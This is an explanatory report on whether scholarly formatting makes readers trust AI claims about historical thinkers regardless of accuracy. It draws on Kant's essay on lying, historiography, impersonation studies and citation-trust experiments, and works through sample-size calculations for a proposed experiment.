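# Does scholarly formatting make people trust AI claims about historical thinkers regardless of accuracy?

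## What does it mean to trust a claim about a past thinker regardless of its accuracy?

People ask AI chatbots what Immanuel Kant, Jeremy Bentham or Confucius thought, and what these thinkers would say about questions they never faced. The answers often resemble academic prose, with citations, cautious wording and a detached tone. In scholarship, a citation lets the reader check a claim, and cautious wording shows how confident the writer is in it. A language model (the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces text using patterns learned from a very large amount of it) can attach the same features to an unsupported claim. The question is whether readers then believe the claim more, regardless of its accuracy.

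To test that, someone first has to sort true claims about a thinker from false ones, which is harder for some kinds of claims than others. Some claims are about the documented record, which covers what a thinker wrote or, according to reliable reports, said. Interpretations are claims about what the record means, and scholars may disagree about them. Extrapolations are claims about what the thinker would say on a question the record leaves open. Kant's views on lying provide an example of each.

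### Kant on lying

In 1797 the writer Benjamin Constant accused a "German philosopher" of holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is pursuing, is hiding in our house. Kant took the charge as aimed at him and accepted that he held this view. In his reply that year, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, he considers a householder who cannot avoid answering yes or no, and concludes that truthfulness is a "sacred unconditional command of reason". He argues that even a lie that wrongs nobody in particular makes declarations in general less credible, and so weakens every right that rests on a contract. He adds that the liar must answer for whatever follows. If the friend has slipped out unnoticed and the lie sends the murderer back into the street, where they meet, the liar is responsible for the result.

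All of this is on record, and a claim about it is accurate if Kant wrote what the claim attributes to him, whether or not he reasoned well. The Kant scholar Jens Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025), but that criticism doesn't affect whether a report of the argument is accurate.

Even the historical record can mislead. English-speaking scholars call the case "the murderer at the door", but Timmermann points out in the *Introduction* (2025) to his book on the essay that neither Kant nor Constant mentions a door. Kant also tells his readers that he had already defended the position in print, which Timmermann finds to be plainly untrue. In the 1770s, Timmermann explains, Kant thought lying was wrong because it breaks a tacit social contract for the exchange of information, which left room for some untruths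 that did not count as lies. By the 1790s, he considered truthfulness an absolute duty that speakers owe to themselves. So the accuracy of "Kant thought lying was always wrong" depends on which period it refers to.

Interpreters disagree about what the essay implies for Kant's wider ethics. Otfried Höffe argues that it contains no dubious rigorism because it deals with rights and sets aside the moral duty of honesty. Timmermann grants that a footnote confines the essay to law, but argues from the same footnote that Kant is just as uncompromising in ethics. Allen Wood reads Kant's pronouncements against lying as rhetorical exaggerations meant to affect his audience. Timmermann objects that, on this reading, Kant lies about lying in order to prevent further lies.

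Specialists reading the same texts disagree about whether Kant's essay on lying is consistent with his other work. Helga Varden thinks it is consistent with the rest of his moral writings. In her entry for the Kant Lexicon, *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, she relies on a distinction between material and formal wrong. The householder who lies does the murderer no material wrong, since the murderer had no right to a truthful reply, but does commit a formal wrong against humanity in general. Timmermann thinks the essay conflicts with the *Doctrine of Right*, a book of legal philosophy that Kant published in the same year.

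An accurate interpretation has to fit the record, including the passages that count against it. This test can rule out some readings (Höffe's has trouble with the footnote), but more than one may pass. An AI answer can also be accurate in a more modest way, by correctly reporting how each scholar reads the essay. It makes a mistake when it presents Varden's or Timmermann's reading simply as what Kant said.

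Kant's essay on lying contains no verdict on undercover policing. Some related passages deal with spies in wartime, and Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez examine them closely in *Kant's Spies* (2025). Kant forbids a state at war to use its own subjects as spies because such methods destroy the trust that a lasting peace would need. Toni Erskine traces his objection mainly to the categorical imperative, Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. If everyone deceived whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe anyone, and deception would stop working. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez think this emphasis is wrong and that trust between states is perhaps the centre of the argument.

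The choice between these readings matters for the police. If deception itself is wrong, an undercover officer does wrong too. If the wrong lies in ruining trust between states that have no common judge, the objection does not obviously apply to an officer who works under a government and its courts. Kant's 1797 essay concerns statements that the speaker cannot avoid making, whereas an undercover officer volunteers his. But Varden argues that on Kant's principles a public official who lies can wrong everyone at once, which would count against the officer. Any claim about Kant's verdict on undercover policing therefore depends on several contestable choices of interpretation.

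Such a verdict could be a prediction of how the historical Kant would have answered if asked. A newly found letter might confirm that, but without one nobody can check it. The verdict could also be a claim about what follows from principles he held, in which case its accuracy depends on whether the interpretation of those principles is sound and the inference valid. Varden makes this second kind of claim about a case Kant never faced, in which a Nazi soldier searches a house for Jews. She concludes that the householder need not tell the truth, and openly ties this conclusion to her own analysis of the essay. *Why Police Shouldn't Be Allowed to Lie to Suspects* is even more cautious about Kant. It argues from "broadly Kantian considerations" about respect for autonomy to a claim about police interrogation, and makes no claim about what Kant would have said.

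### Skinner and Rorty on crediting the dead with doctrines

Historians of philosophy were arguing about these boundaries long before chatbots. The historian Quentin Skinner gave the best-known warning in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), where he says that a description of what someone meant or did cannot be correct if that person could never have come to accept it as correct.

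Skinner's example is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval political writer who made some Aristotelian remarks about the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern commentators, who know the doctrine that political freedom requires separating those powers, debated whether Marsilius held it or even founded it. Skinner calls the debate meaningless. The doctrine grew out of a theory about the fall of the Roman Republic that writers first proposed some two centuries after Marsilius died, and his discussion was not about political freedom. Even the experts who concluded that he didn't hold the doctrine argued from his text, as though he could have taken part in a debate whose terms did not yet exist.

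Skinner has the same complaint about "anticipations", such as when a historian credits Locke with anticipating Berkeley's metaphysics, which Locke can hardly have intended to do. He also objects to historians who make a thinker's views seem more coherent than they were. Textbooks present the liberal views Locke held in his fifties, but at thirty he defended a markedly authoritarian position. A historian could make the same mistake with Kant, who changed his mind about lying.

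Skinner went further and held that philosophy has no perennial problems, only individual answers to individual questions. If so, it is a mistake to ask what Kant would say about modern police. That thesis remains in dispute (*Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* criticizes his later position), but his rule about descriptions does not depend on it. The rule excludes the claim that Kant *opposed* undercover policing if he was writing only about war. The claim that he *would have* opposed it does not describe anything he did, so it needs a different test.

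In *The historiography of philosophy* (1984), the philosopher Richard Rorty separates historical reconstruction, which keeps to the thinker's own terms and context, from rational reconstruction, which treats the thinker as a colleague in a present-day argument. He thinks philosophers should do both, but separately. Historical reconstruction follows Skinner's rule, though Rorty allows it to include some imagined conversation. Historians might well agree on what Locke would have said to Hobbes if Hobbes had lived a few decades longer, and a manuscript might turn up to confirm it. There is no reason to expect rational reconstructions to converge, because, Rorty writes, followers of Frege, Popper or Heidegger will each "re-educate Plato in a different way" before arguing with him.

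Claims that extrapolate from the record can therefore fall on either side of Rorty's division. The imagined conversation between Locke and Hobbes goes beyond the record, but it stays within a vocabulary both men had, and evidence could bear on it. A claim about what Plato would say about a modern theory of reference depends mostly on who does the imagined re-educating. A claim about Kant's view of undercover policing falls somewhere between, because he knew about spies and governments but died in 1804, before the modern detective force existed.

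Rorty did not think the separation could ever be complete. Michael Ayers wanted historical reconstruction to come first, but Rorty argued that a reader cannot find out much about what past thinkers meant without also judging how much truth they knew. Hangai, in *What Is Rational Reconstruction in the History of Philosophy?*, describes philosophers who gather positions and arguments from old texts for present use, sometimes without caring whether the thinker held exactly those views. There is nothing wrong with this if the reader knows it is being done, but a chatbot's answer that begins "Kant would say" usually gives no sign of whether it is reporting Kant's views or adapting them for present use.

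### What a citation can be right or wrong about

Scholarly formatting means citations, hedges and academic tone, considered apart from whether the content is true. A citation names a source for a claim. A hedge is wording that limits the writer's commitment, such as "may", "arguably" or "I am not sure". Academic tone is the impersonal, technical manner of specialist writing. Take the bare sentence "Kant would have opposed undercover policing". A chatbot could write instead that, given the unconditional duty of veracity in the 1797 essay, Kant would arguably have regarded covert police deception as impermissible. The reader gets a work to look up, a sign of caution and a specialist's vocabulary, while the step from murderers to policemen is as long as it was before. ("Arguably" does weaken the claim a little, so an experimenter who wants to vary the formatting and nothing else will have more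 trouble with hedges than with tone.)

When a claim has a citation, three properties are easy to confuse. Claim accuracy is whether the claim is correct. Citation validity is whether the cited source exists and the citation identifies it correctly. Citation support is whether the source backs the claim. Almost any combination of the three can occur, as these invented examples of chatbot citations show.

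| Claim | Cited source | Claim accurate? | Citation valid? | Citation supports claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1797 Kant called truthfulness an unconditional duty | Kant's 1797 essay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same claim | A journal article that does not exist | Yes | No | No |
| In the 1770s Kant left room for some untruths | Kant's 1797 essay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kant had defended his 1797 view in print before | Kant's 1797 essay | No | Yes | Yes |
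| Kant would have opposed undercover policing | Kant's 1797 essay | Open | Yes | A premise only |

The fourth row is awkward because a reader who looked up the reference would find Kant himself affirming a false claim. The last row may show the most common problem with extrapolations. The essay exists and discusses lying, so a reader who checked it quickly would find nothing wrong, but nothing in it supports the conclusion about the police. The commentators on Marsilius similarly cited a real passage for a doctrine it did not contain.

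### A simple model of trust

Suppose an experimenter shows people claims about thinkers and asks them to rate their trust in each from 0 to 100. A small equation separates the possible effects:

Trust = a + bF + cA + dFA

F is 1 if the claim has scholarly formatting and 0 if it is plain. A is 1 if the claim is accurate and 0 if it is not. Then a is the average trust in a plain false claim, and c is how much more people trust a plain claim when it is true. Formatting adds b to trust in a false claim and b + d to trust in a true one, so d is how much more formatting raises trust in true claims than in false ones. Here are three invented sets of ratings, all with a = 40 and c = 10.

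| Invented pattern | Plain, false | Formatted, false | Plain, true | Formatted, true | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rise | 40 | 55 | 50 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| Larger rise for true claims | 40 | 45 | 50 | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Rise for true claims only | 40 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 20 |

With an equal rise, formatting adds 15 points of trust whether the claim is true or false, so the gap between them stays at 10 points and readers tell true from false no better than before. This is trust regardless of accuracy in the strict sense, with b above zero and d at zero. In the middle row, the gap widens from 10 points to 30, so formatting helps readers discriminate, perhaps because the citations let them check, but it still raises trust in false claims by 5 points. A positive d is therefore a good sign, but it doesn't rule out added trust in false claims. It also doesn't show that trust is calibrated,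 meaning higher for accurate claims *by the right amount*. To test that, the experimenter also has to know how often claims that readers trust to a given degree are true.

Readers may be reasonable even if b is positive, because they cannot see A. If answers that look scholarly are right more often in ordinary life, it is sensible to trust them somewhat more, and an experiment that assigns formatting at random deliberately breaks the link between formatting and accuracy. How much extra trust is sensible depends on how reliable formatted AI answers are.

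The model combines citations, hedges and tone in F, so if citations raised trust and hedges lowered it, b could be near zero even though both effects were large. The model also needs a value for A. Experimenters can look this up for claims about the documented record. For interpretations, they might count a claim as accurate if specialists consider it defensible, which is a less strict standard. Many extrapolations have no agreed value of A, so an experiment could show that formatting raises trust in them but could not split the rise into b and d.

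Finally, "trust" can refer to different measurements. Self-reported trust is how much people say they trust an answer when asked to rate it. Reliance is acting on the answer, for instance by dropping their own answer for the AI's, and overreliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Preference is which of two answers people pick. Developers use records of these choices, called preference data, to rank and train models. A student might give a formatted answer about Kant a high trust rating but still open the essay before quoting it, which is high trust with little reliance. She might also prefer an answer with citations to one without because it is easier to check, yet believe neither. Preference data cannot show whether people trusted the winning answer at all, because a choice between two answers reflects only the difference between them, and the baseline a in the equation cancels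 out.

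## Can readers tell a thinker's own views from an AI's imitation?

Researchers have tested this with a contemporary philosopher and with British politicians, and in both cases many readers took the AI's imitation for the person's own words. Nobody seems to have tested it with historical thinkers such as Kant or Confucius. Both studies measured whether an answer could pass as the person's own, not whether it represented the person's views accurately, and neither varied citations or hedges.

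### Daniel Dennett and GPT-3

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser further trained GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. For each question, they collected four of the model's answers, without selecting the best ones, and mixed them with Dennett's. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

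The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer over the machine's 51% of the time, though Schwitzgebel and colleagues had predicted 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose at least one machine answer more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%. Ordinary participants, who had to find the answer of "an actual human philosopher", got 1.20 out of 5 right on average, compared with the 1 expected from guessing.

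These scores include lucky guesses. If a reader recognises the real answer with probability k and otherwise picks one of the five at random, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/5. Solving for k gives the last column of this table.

| Group | People | Score | Score by guessing | Implied recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 20% | 39% |
| Philosophy blog readers | 302 | 48% | 20% | 35% |
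| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% | 20% | 5% |

The calculation is crude because some readers probably ruled out one or two bad answers and guessed among the rest. If so, they recognised Dennett's own answers even less often than the table suggests.

A reader who picks the wrong answer may still have a correct belief about Dennett, because a machine answer might state his view correctly in words he never used. An answer can also imitate his manner but get the view wrong. This is one reason to study a living philosopher. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Strasser liked that the team could ask Dennett, unlike Kant, what he thought of the generated answers. A thinker's own verdict comes close to measuring accuracy, but the scores in the table only show how often people identified the author.

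It is hard to say how the 51% would apply to someone asking a chatbot about Kant. The experts could compare five answers and knew that exactly one was real, whereas a student using a chatbot usually sees only one answer. Dennett also wrote in English with a recognisable style. Most English-speaking readers know Kant and Confucius only in translation, so they have less of a personal style to go by.

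The model is also old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer one. A review of language models in research, *From Text to Discovery* (2026), still relies on the GPT-3 result. Newer models would probably fool more people. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a Turing test (in which people try to tell a machine from a person by talking to both) that included GPT-4.5. Ben Bergen, who worked on it, thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems. But seeming human in conversation is easier than passing as a particular philosopher to people who have read him.

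The closest follow-up, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), asked 16 philosophy students and scholars in China to judge the quality of answers instead of their authorship. The participants first wrote questions they thought would best separate human answers from machine ones. Eleven other philosophers, all with doctorates or professorships, each answered one question a year. GPT-3.5 answered all the questions in 2023, GPT-4 in 2024 and GPT-4.5 in 2025. The 16 participants then scored the anonymous answers from 1 to 5 on criteria they had drawn up.

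| Year | Model | Average for the model | Average for the philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the model scored higher than the philosophers on all six criteria, including originality (3.8 to 3.6), which the same raters told interviewers it lacked. Only 12 raters were left by then, and Meng and colleagues describe their statistical analysis as unfinished, so the exact gaps don't mean much. The model scored 4.5 for accuracy against the philosophers' 4.1, but in the terms of the trust model, this measures how accurate the raters believed the answers to be. That belief could rise with the polish of the prose even if the number of mistakes stayed the same.

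### Politicians on *Question Time*

For *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) used 520 answers that guests had given on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. Half the guests were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and medical experts. For each answer, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the same question and the opening paragraph of the guest's Wikipedia article, and told it to reply as that person in about 200 words. A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated the responses, believing they all came from the programme.

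The main rating was authenticity, or how likely it seemed that the named person had really given the response. The table shows how much higher the generated responses scored than the real ones, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference in average ratings divided by the ratings' standard deviation (their typical spread).

| What participants saw | Authenticity | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
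| One response, with the speaker's name | 0.66 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Real and generated responses side by side | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| One response, with the speaker's name and biography | 0.28 | Not rated | Not rated |

People seem to have been harder to fool when they could compare the two responses. However, the side-by-side figures come from direct comparisons, so they are not on quite the same scale as the others. The group that saw biographies also judged one response at a time, and its result was 0.28, so 0.66 is probably too high as a general estimate. Even so, people judged the generated responses more authentic all three times.

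The generated responses were all false as reports of what these people said on the programme, yet participants found them more believable than the true ones. This is close to the worry about an invented Kant quotation. It is less clear whether the responses also misrepresented what the speakers *thought*. Participants who saw both versions judged about half of the pairs to differ in content and only about a third to be similar. But a difference in content doesn't prove that the model misrepresented the person's views, because a politician can give two different answers to a question and believe both. The similarity of a pair was only weakly correlated with how authentic the response seemed (−0.16).

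Herbold and colleagues also took some real answers and attributed them to other guests at random. Participants rated these less authentic than the same answers with the right name (d = 0.46), and the gap with the generated answers was larger (d = 0.71). So readers notice when an answer doesn't suit the speaker, but a language model is good at producing answers that do. In the biography condition, participants read the same Wikipedia paragraph that the model had worked from, so a response that fitted the speaker's public image would have looked right to them. A chatbot that reproduces the textbook account of Kant might pass with most readers in the same way, including on points where the textbook is wrong.

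The study's most relevant evidence on scholarly formatting is its analysis of language. The generated responses had more nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs, such as "implementation" (d = 1.39), and a more varied vocabulary (d = 1.67). They also repeated many more words from the question (d = 1.81). The real speakers said "I think" and similar phrases much more often (d = −1.05), but their answers were transcripts of people talking unprepared on television. Because all these differences occurred together, the study can't show which of them raised the ratings, or whether any did, so it can't establish that a formal tone with few hedges makes a response more believable.

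*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a smaller study, has more direct but weaker evidence about tone. Its interviewees had used a chatbot for voters to learn about political parties' positions. Most knew that such systems make mistakes, but few questioned what this one told them. They gave its professional tone as one reason they trusted it, and they had accepted its recommendations at face value until someone reminded them that it could be inaccurate. However, people can be wrong about why they trusted something, and the researchers didn't test a version with a different tone.

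### Chatbots that speak as historical figures

By 2026, visitors to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library could question a life-size digital Roosevelt. Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Living Library* that the exhibit draws on about 300,000 records and speaks in the first person to hundreds of visitors a day. It must not mention anything that happened after Roosevelt's death, but visitors often ask about present-day subjects. The designers therefore have it recast a modern question as a similar one from Roosevelt's own time that his papers address, and answer from those papers.

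This is a sensible way to stop the system from making up facts, but it is still extrapolation, since someone or something has to decide that the two questions are alike. The same difficulty arises in applying Kant's remarks on wartime spies to undercover policing. A visitor who hears Roosevelt answer in his own voice may not notice that the answer depends on this judgement as well as on the documented record. Wang and colleagues describe lessons from running the exhibit but report no controlled test, so there is no measure of how often the parallels hold up or how far visitors believe them.

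Designers of other museum chatbots have had trouble keeping them to the facts. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes user tests in which one chatbot often departed from its instructions. Test users in the pilot study for *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) tended to focus on personal stories, and one suggestion is to design for that, so that visitors treat the conversation as partly fiction. *If These Walls Could Talk* describes a similar experiment, in which a chatbot plays the hero of the Danish novel *Pelle the Conqueror*. If Pelle says he loves sushi, the mistake does little harm, but it would matter more in the authoritative voice of a museum guide. That seems plausible, but nobody compared how many visitors believed each voice. A chatbot playing Kant would be an awkward case, because it is obviously a performance, yet people ask it questions to find out what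 Kant thought.

Studies in education have mostly measured engagement and learning. In *Mirroring the Past* (2026), 36 people learned history from videos presented by an AI-generated ancestor with their own face and voice, and from videos with an unrelated presenter. They felt more absorbed in the ancestor's videos and more closely connected to the ancestor, but scored lower on the quiz about those videos. The study didn't test trust or use a real historical figure, but it shows that people can respond better to a presenter while learning less. Werner (2026), in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, compared how differently configured language models answered questions from a history textbook. In one configuration, Werner instructed the model to write as a scientist, which is close to varying academic tone, but the study compared the texts, not readers' reactions to them.

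None of this research on historical chatbots measures both the accuracy of the answers and people's trust in them, so we can't tell whether people trust the true answers more than the false ones.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary scholarly formatting and accuracy independently for claims about historical thinkers. Such an experiment would be useful because *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on an assistant for civil rights archives, cites earlier work in which even random citations raised trust. The experiment would vary whether a claim has scholarly formatting, whether it is accurate, and whether it concerns the documented record or extrapolates from it. It could use four invented claims about Kant, each in a plain and a formatted version, for a total of eight conditions.

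| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Documented record | In 1797 Kant held that truthfulness is an unconditional duty | In 1797 Kant held that we may lie to a murderer to save a friend |
| Extrapolation | Kant would have condemned a police officer who lied in court about body-camera footage | Kant would have approved of that lie if it put a guilty person in prison |

The extrapolations are deliberately easy, and nearly all specialists would agree on them. With harder cases, such as undercover policing, the experimenter has no answer key. A living philosopher could provide one by writing down answers to new questions before anyone generates the claims. For a dead thinker, the experimenter could hold back part of the record. They could write claims that extrapolate from Kant's lectures of the 1770s to the murderer's question, then mark them against the 1797 essay. Kant changed his mind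 in between, so some careful extrapolations would turn out false, which is realistic. This test would only work with participants who didn't know the essay, which probably rules out specialists.

Formatted true claims would tend to have better citations than formatted false ones, because a false claim usually has no source that supports it. If participants could open the sources, they might trust the true claims more because they had checked them. To isolate the effect of appearance, the experimenter could attach a real but irrelevant work to every formatted claim, true or false, and give participants no access to it. Giving a second group access to sources that are relevant where possible would show how much checking helps. The experimenter should also vary citations, hedges and tone separately.

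Participants should know that the answers come from an AI. Herbold and colleagues told their participants this only at the end. Participants should also do more than rate a claim, for instance by deciding whether to quote it in an essay.

### How many people the experiment would need

The most important result would be the interaction between formatting and accuracy, which is the effect of formatting on trust in true claims minus its effect on trust in false ones. This interaction could easily be small. For example, if formatting raised trust by 0.30 standard deviations for true claims and 0.15 for false ones, the interaction would be 0.15 standard deviations.

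To find out how many people it takes to detect that, consider the four conditions for documented claims alone (plain or formatted, accurate or inaccurate), with n people in each and each person rating one claim. If we measure trust in standard deviations, the average in each condition has a variance of 1/n. The interaction combines four such averages, so its variance is 4/n and its standard error is 2/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. Setting 0.15 equal to 2.8 × 2/√n gives:

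n = 4 × 2.8² / 0.15² ≈ 1,394

That is 1,394 people in each of the four conditions, or 5,576 in total. Detecting an overall effect of formatting of the same size, averaged over true and false claims, would take only a quarter as many. The larger sample size may be partly why nobody has run the experiment. The Dennett study had 425 participants and the *Question Time* study 948, though most of them judged several answers each.

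Adding extrapolations makes eight conditions. The same 5,576 people, now 697 per condition, would still be enough to detect an interaction of 0.15 between formatting and accuracy, averaged over both kinds of claim. Detecting a difference of 0.15 in that interaction between documented claims and extrapolations would require about 2,788 people per condition, or 22,300 in total.

Larger effects can be detected with far fewer participants. In one of the invented patterns in the previous section, formatting widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 20 points out of 100. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, that interaction would be 0.8 standard deviations, and 49 people per condition would be enough to detect it.

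A small experiment would be most misleading if it found no interaction between formatting and accuracy, because that is the result we would expect if formatting raised trust equally for accurate and inaccurate claims. With 49 people per condition, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.56 standard deviations either way, so an estimate of zero would be very weak evidence that the effect is equal. With 1,394 per condition, the interval would extend about 0.1 standard deviations either way, which is narrow enough to rule out a large interaction.

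The experiment would need fewer participants if each person rated several claims. If everyone rates one claim in each of the four conditions, and each person's ratings correlate at 0.3, it needs about 976 people in total. Each person would have to see four different claims, since a participant who saw the same claim with and without citations would quickly guess the experiment's purpose.

Adding participants can't make up for testing too few claims. If all the false claims were about Kant's essay on lying, the result might depend on how well people knew that essay. The experimenter would need dozens of claims about several thinkers, with each claim shown plain to some participants and formatted to others, and an analysis that allows the effect of formatting to vary from claim to claim.

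## Do citations raise trust even when they do not support the answer?

Citations probably raise trust even when they don't support the answer, though the effect looks small. In two experiments from spring 2024, people trusted AI answers slightly more when they had citations, and there was no convincing evidence that bad citations raised trust less than good ones. Both experiments changed only the citations, so they can't show whether citations make people believe false answers in particular. A third experiment, from 2025, did use false answers, but showing sources had no significant effect. None of the three included claims about historical thinkers.

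### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 paid participants each type ten questions of their own into a website. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one citation or five. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got valid ones and 87 got random ones.

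The citations labelled "valid" may not have supported the answers. After GPT-4 answered, the site searched Google for pages relevant to the answer and attached the top results. GPT-4 had not drawn on those pages, and the researchers report no check that the pages supported its answer. Random citations were pages the site had found for earlier participants' questions, so someone who asked about back pain might get a page about the moon.

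Ding and colleagues found that average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation accounted for nearly all of the increase, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. In a regression that controlled for age, education, politics and other characteristics, having citations added 0.394 points and random citations subtracted 0.268, for a net gain of 0.126. The researchers conclude in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random, and they repeat this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, the version published in April 2025.

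A net gain of 0.126 is weak support for that conclusion. The researchers directly compared random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). This comparison is also hard to interpret because the people who check citations may be those who already doubt the answer.

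The regression also makes the results look more precise than they are. The printed command for the statistics program Stata treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. Some people are generous raters and others are strict, so ten ratings from one person tell us less about citations than one rating each from ten people. If each person gives m ratings, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger than the regression assumes by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten ratings and an assumed correlation of 0.3, that gives:

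1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. The table shows the effect on the three comparisons. Ding and colleagues give no standard error for the last one, so its row gives rough estimates based on the group sizes and the spread of the ratings.

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error if ratings are independent | Standard error if correlation is 0.3 | 95% interval if correlation is 0.3 |
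|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid citations against none | 0.394 | 0.091 | 0.174 | 0.05 to 0.74 |
| Random citations against valid | −0.268 | 0.087 | 0.168 | −0.60 to 0.06 |
| Random citations against none | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.206 | −0.28 to 0.53 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. The gain from random citations would not be significant even if the ratings were independent, because it is only 1.2 standard errors. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and if the true value were above about 0.44, the first comparison would not be significant either.

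The printed figures are also inconsistent. If valid citations added 0.394 and random ones 0.126, the average gain for everyone who saw citations should be about 0.28, but it is 0.41 when calculated from the average ratings. Adjusting for factors such as age and politics shouldn't change the result that much, because people were assigned to groups at random. The researchers describe their design as three numbers of citations by two types, so they may also have coded the people who saw no citations as "random" or "valid". If so, 0.126 doesn't measure the effect of random citations.

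The website's design gives a better reason to think that random citations raised trust. Each citation appeared as a bracketed number, and its web address appeared only when the participant hovered over it. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77%. For the other 90%, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one, so nothing on the screen could have made people trust it less.

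This also makes the deficit of 0.268 for random citations suspicious. If it came entirely from answers people checked, and they checked both kinds equally often, the ratings of those answers would have had to fall by about 2.7 points (0.268 / 0.0977). But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. People might have found a random citation and then trusted later answers less, but Ding and colleagues looked for this and found no significant drop. Most of the deficit probably comes from something else, such as chance differences between the people in the two groups.

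If citations raised trust in this experiment, random citations almost certainly did too, at least when nobody checked them, because people were reacting mostly to the number in brackets.

### Broken and irrelevant links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. The researchers typed nine queries into Google and saved the answers from its AI search feature, now called AI Overviews. Five queries concerned policy debates, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and the effects of climate change. Every participant saw all nine answers, with the text unchanged. One group of 814 people saw no references, and another of 785 saw clickable reference links. Four other groups saw other versions of the page.

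Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged all five. References raised this average by 0.091 points and participants' willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points.

These effects are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust would rise by about 1.5 points, compared with about 4 points for valid citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

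Li and Aral's main analysis, like Ding and colleagues', treats repeated ratings by one person as independent. It estimates the trust effect at 0.091 with a standard error of 0.020, which implies a p-value far below 0.001. They also tested the result by randomisation inference, reassigning people to groups at random 500 times and counting how often an effect at least as large appeared. This test gave a much larger p-value of 0.030.

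A p-value of 0.030 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.042, roughly twice the printed one. With nine ratings per person, the formula above implies a correlation of about 0.4 between two ratings by the same person. This rough estimate suggests that assuming 0.3 for the earlier experiment was not too pessimistic. With a correlation of 0.4, the effect of valid citations in that experiment is only just significant.

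Li and Aral then tested whether the quality of the references mattered. For seven of the nine answers, they made a second version with one bad link. They left out the other two because their original references were already faulty. The bad link was broken or invalid in five of the new versions and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the reference group saw the bad-link version of three of these seven answers.

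Trust was 0.021 points lower with the bad links (standard error 0.014), which is not a statistically significant difference. It is also about as large as the noise, since Li and Aral found differences of −0.012 to −0.028 when they ran the same comparison in three groups whose answers didn't change at all.

The evidence is much weaker for irrelevant links alone, the kind that corresponds to poor citation support. The estimate for the two answers with such links was −0.009, with a standard error of 0.066 and a 95% interval of about −0.14 to 0.12. That interval is wide enough that an irrelevant link could cancel the whole benefit of having references. A more basic limitation is that the researchers replaced only one link per answer and left any others intact. A chatbot answer about Kant in which every reference is invented might do worse, at least with readers who try more than one.

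References raised trust significantly on three of the nine topics: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police and policies against inflation. The effect was not significant on the other six, which included gun control, vaccines and climate change. References may still have had an effect on those six, since an effect as small as the average of 0.091 is hard to detect one topic at a time. A separate test found that the effect varied between topics, but nine topics are too few to tell why.

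The inflation answer was partly wrong. It recommended increasing government spending and cutting taxes, which are measures against *deflation*, and an article it cited presented them as such. References still raised trust in this answer. The vaccine answer was also wrong, because it misreported the age range in its own source, but references did not significantly raise trust in it. Li and Aral found these errors by accident, and two answers are too few to support a general conclusion about false claims.

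They also showed one group answers with coloured highlighting, as a way of marking doubtful statements. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, more than references raised it.

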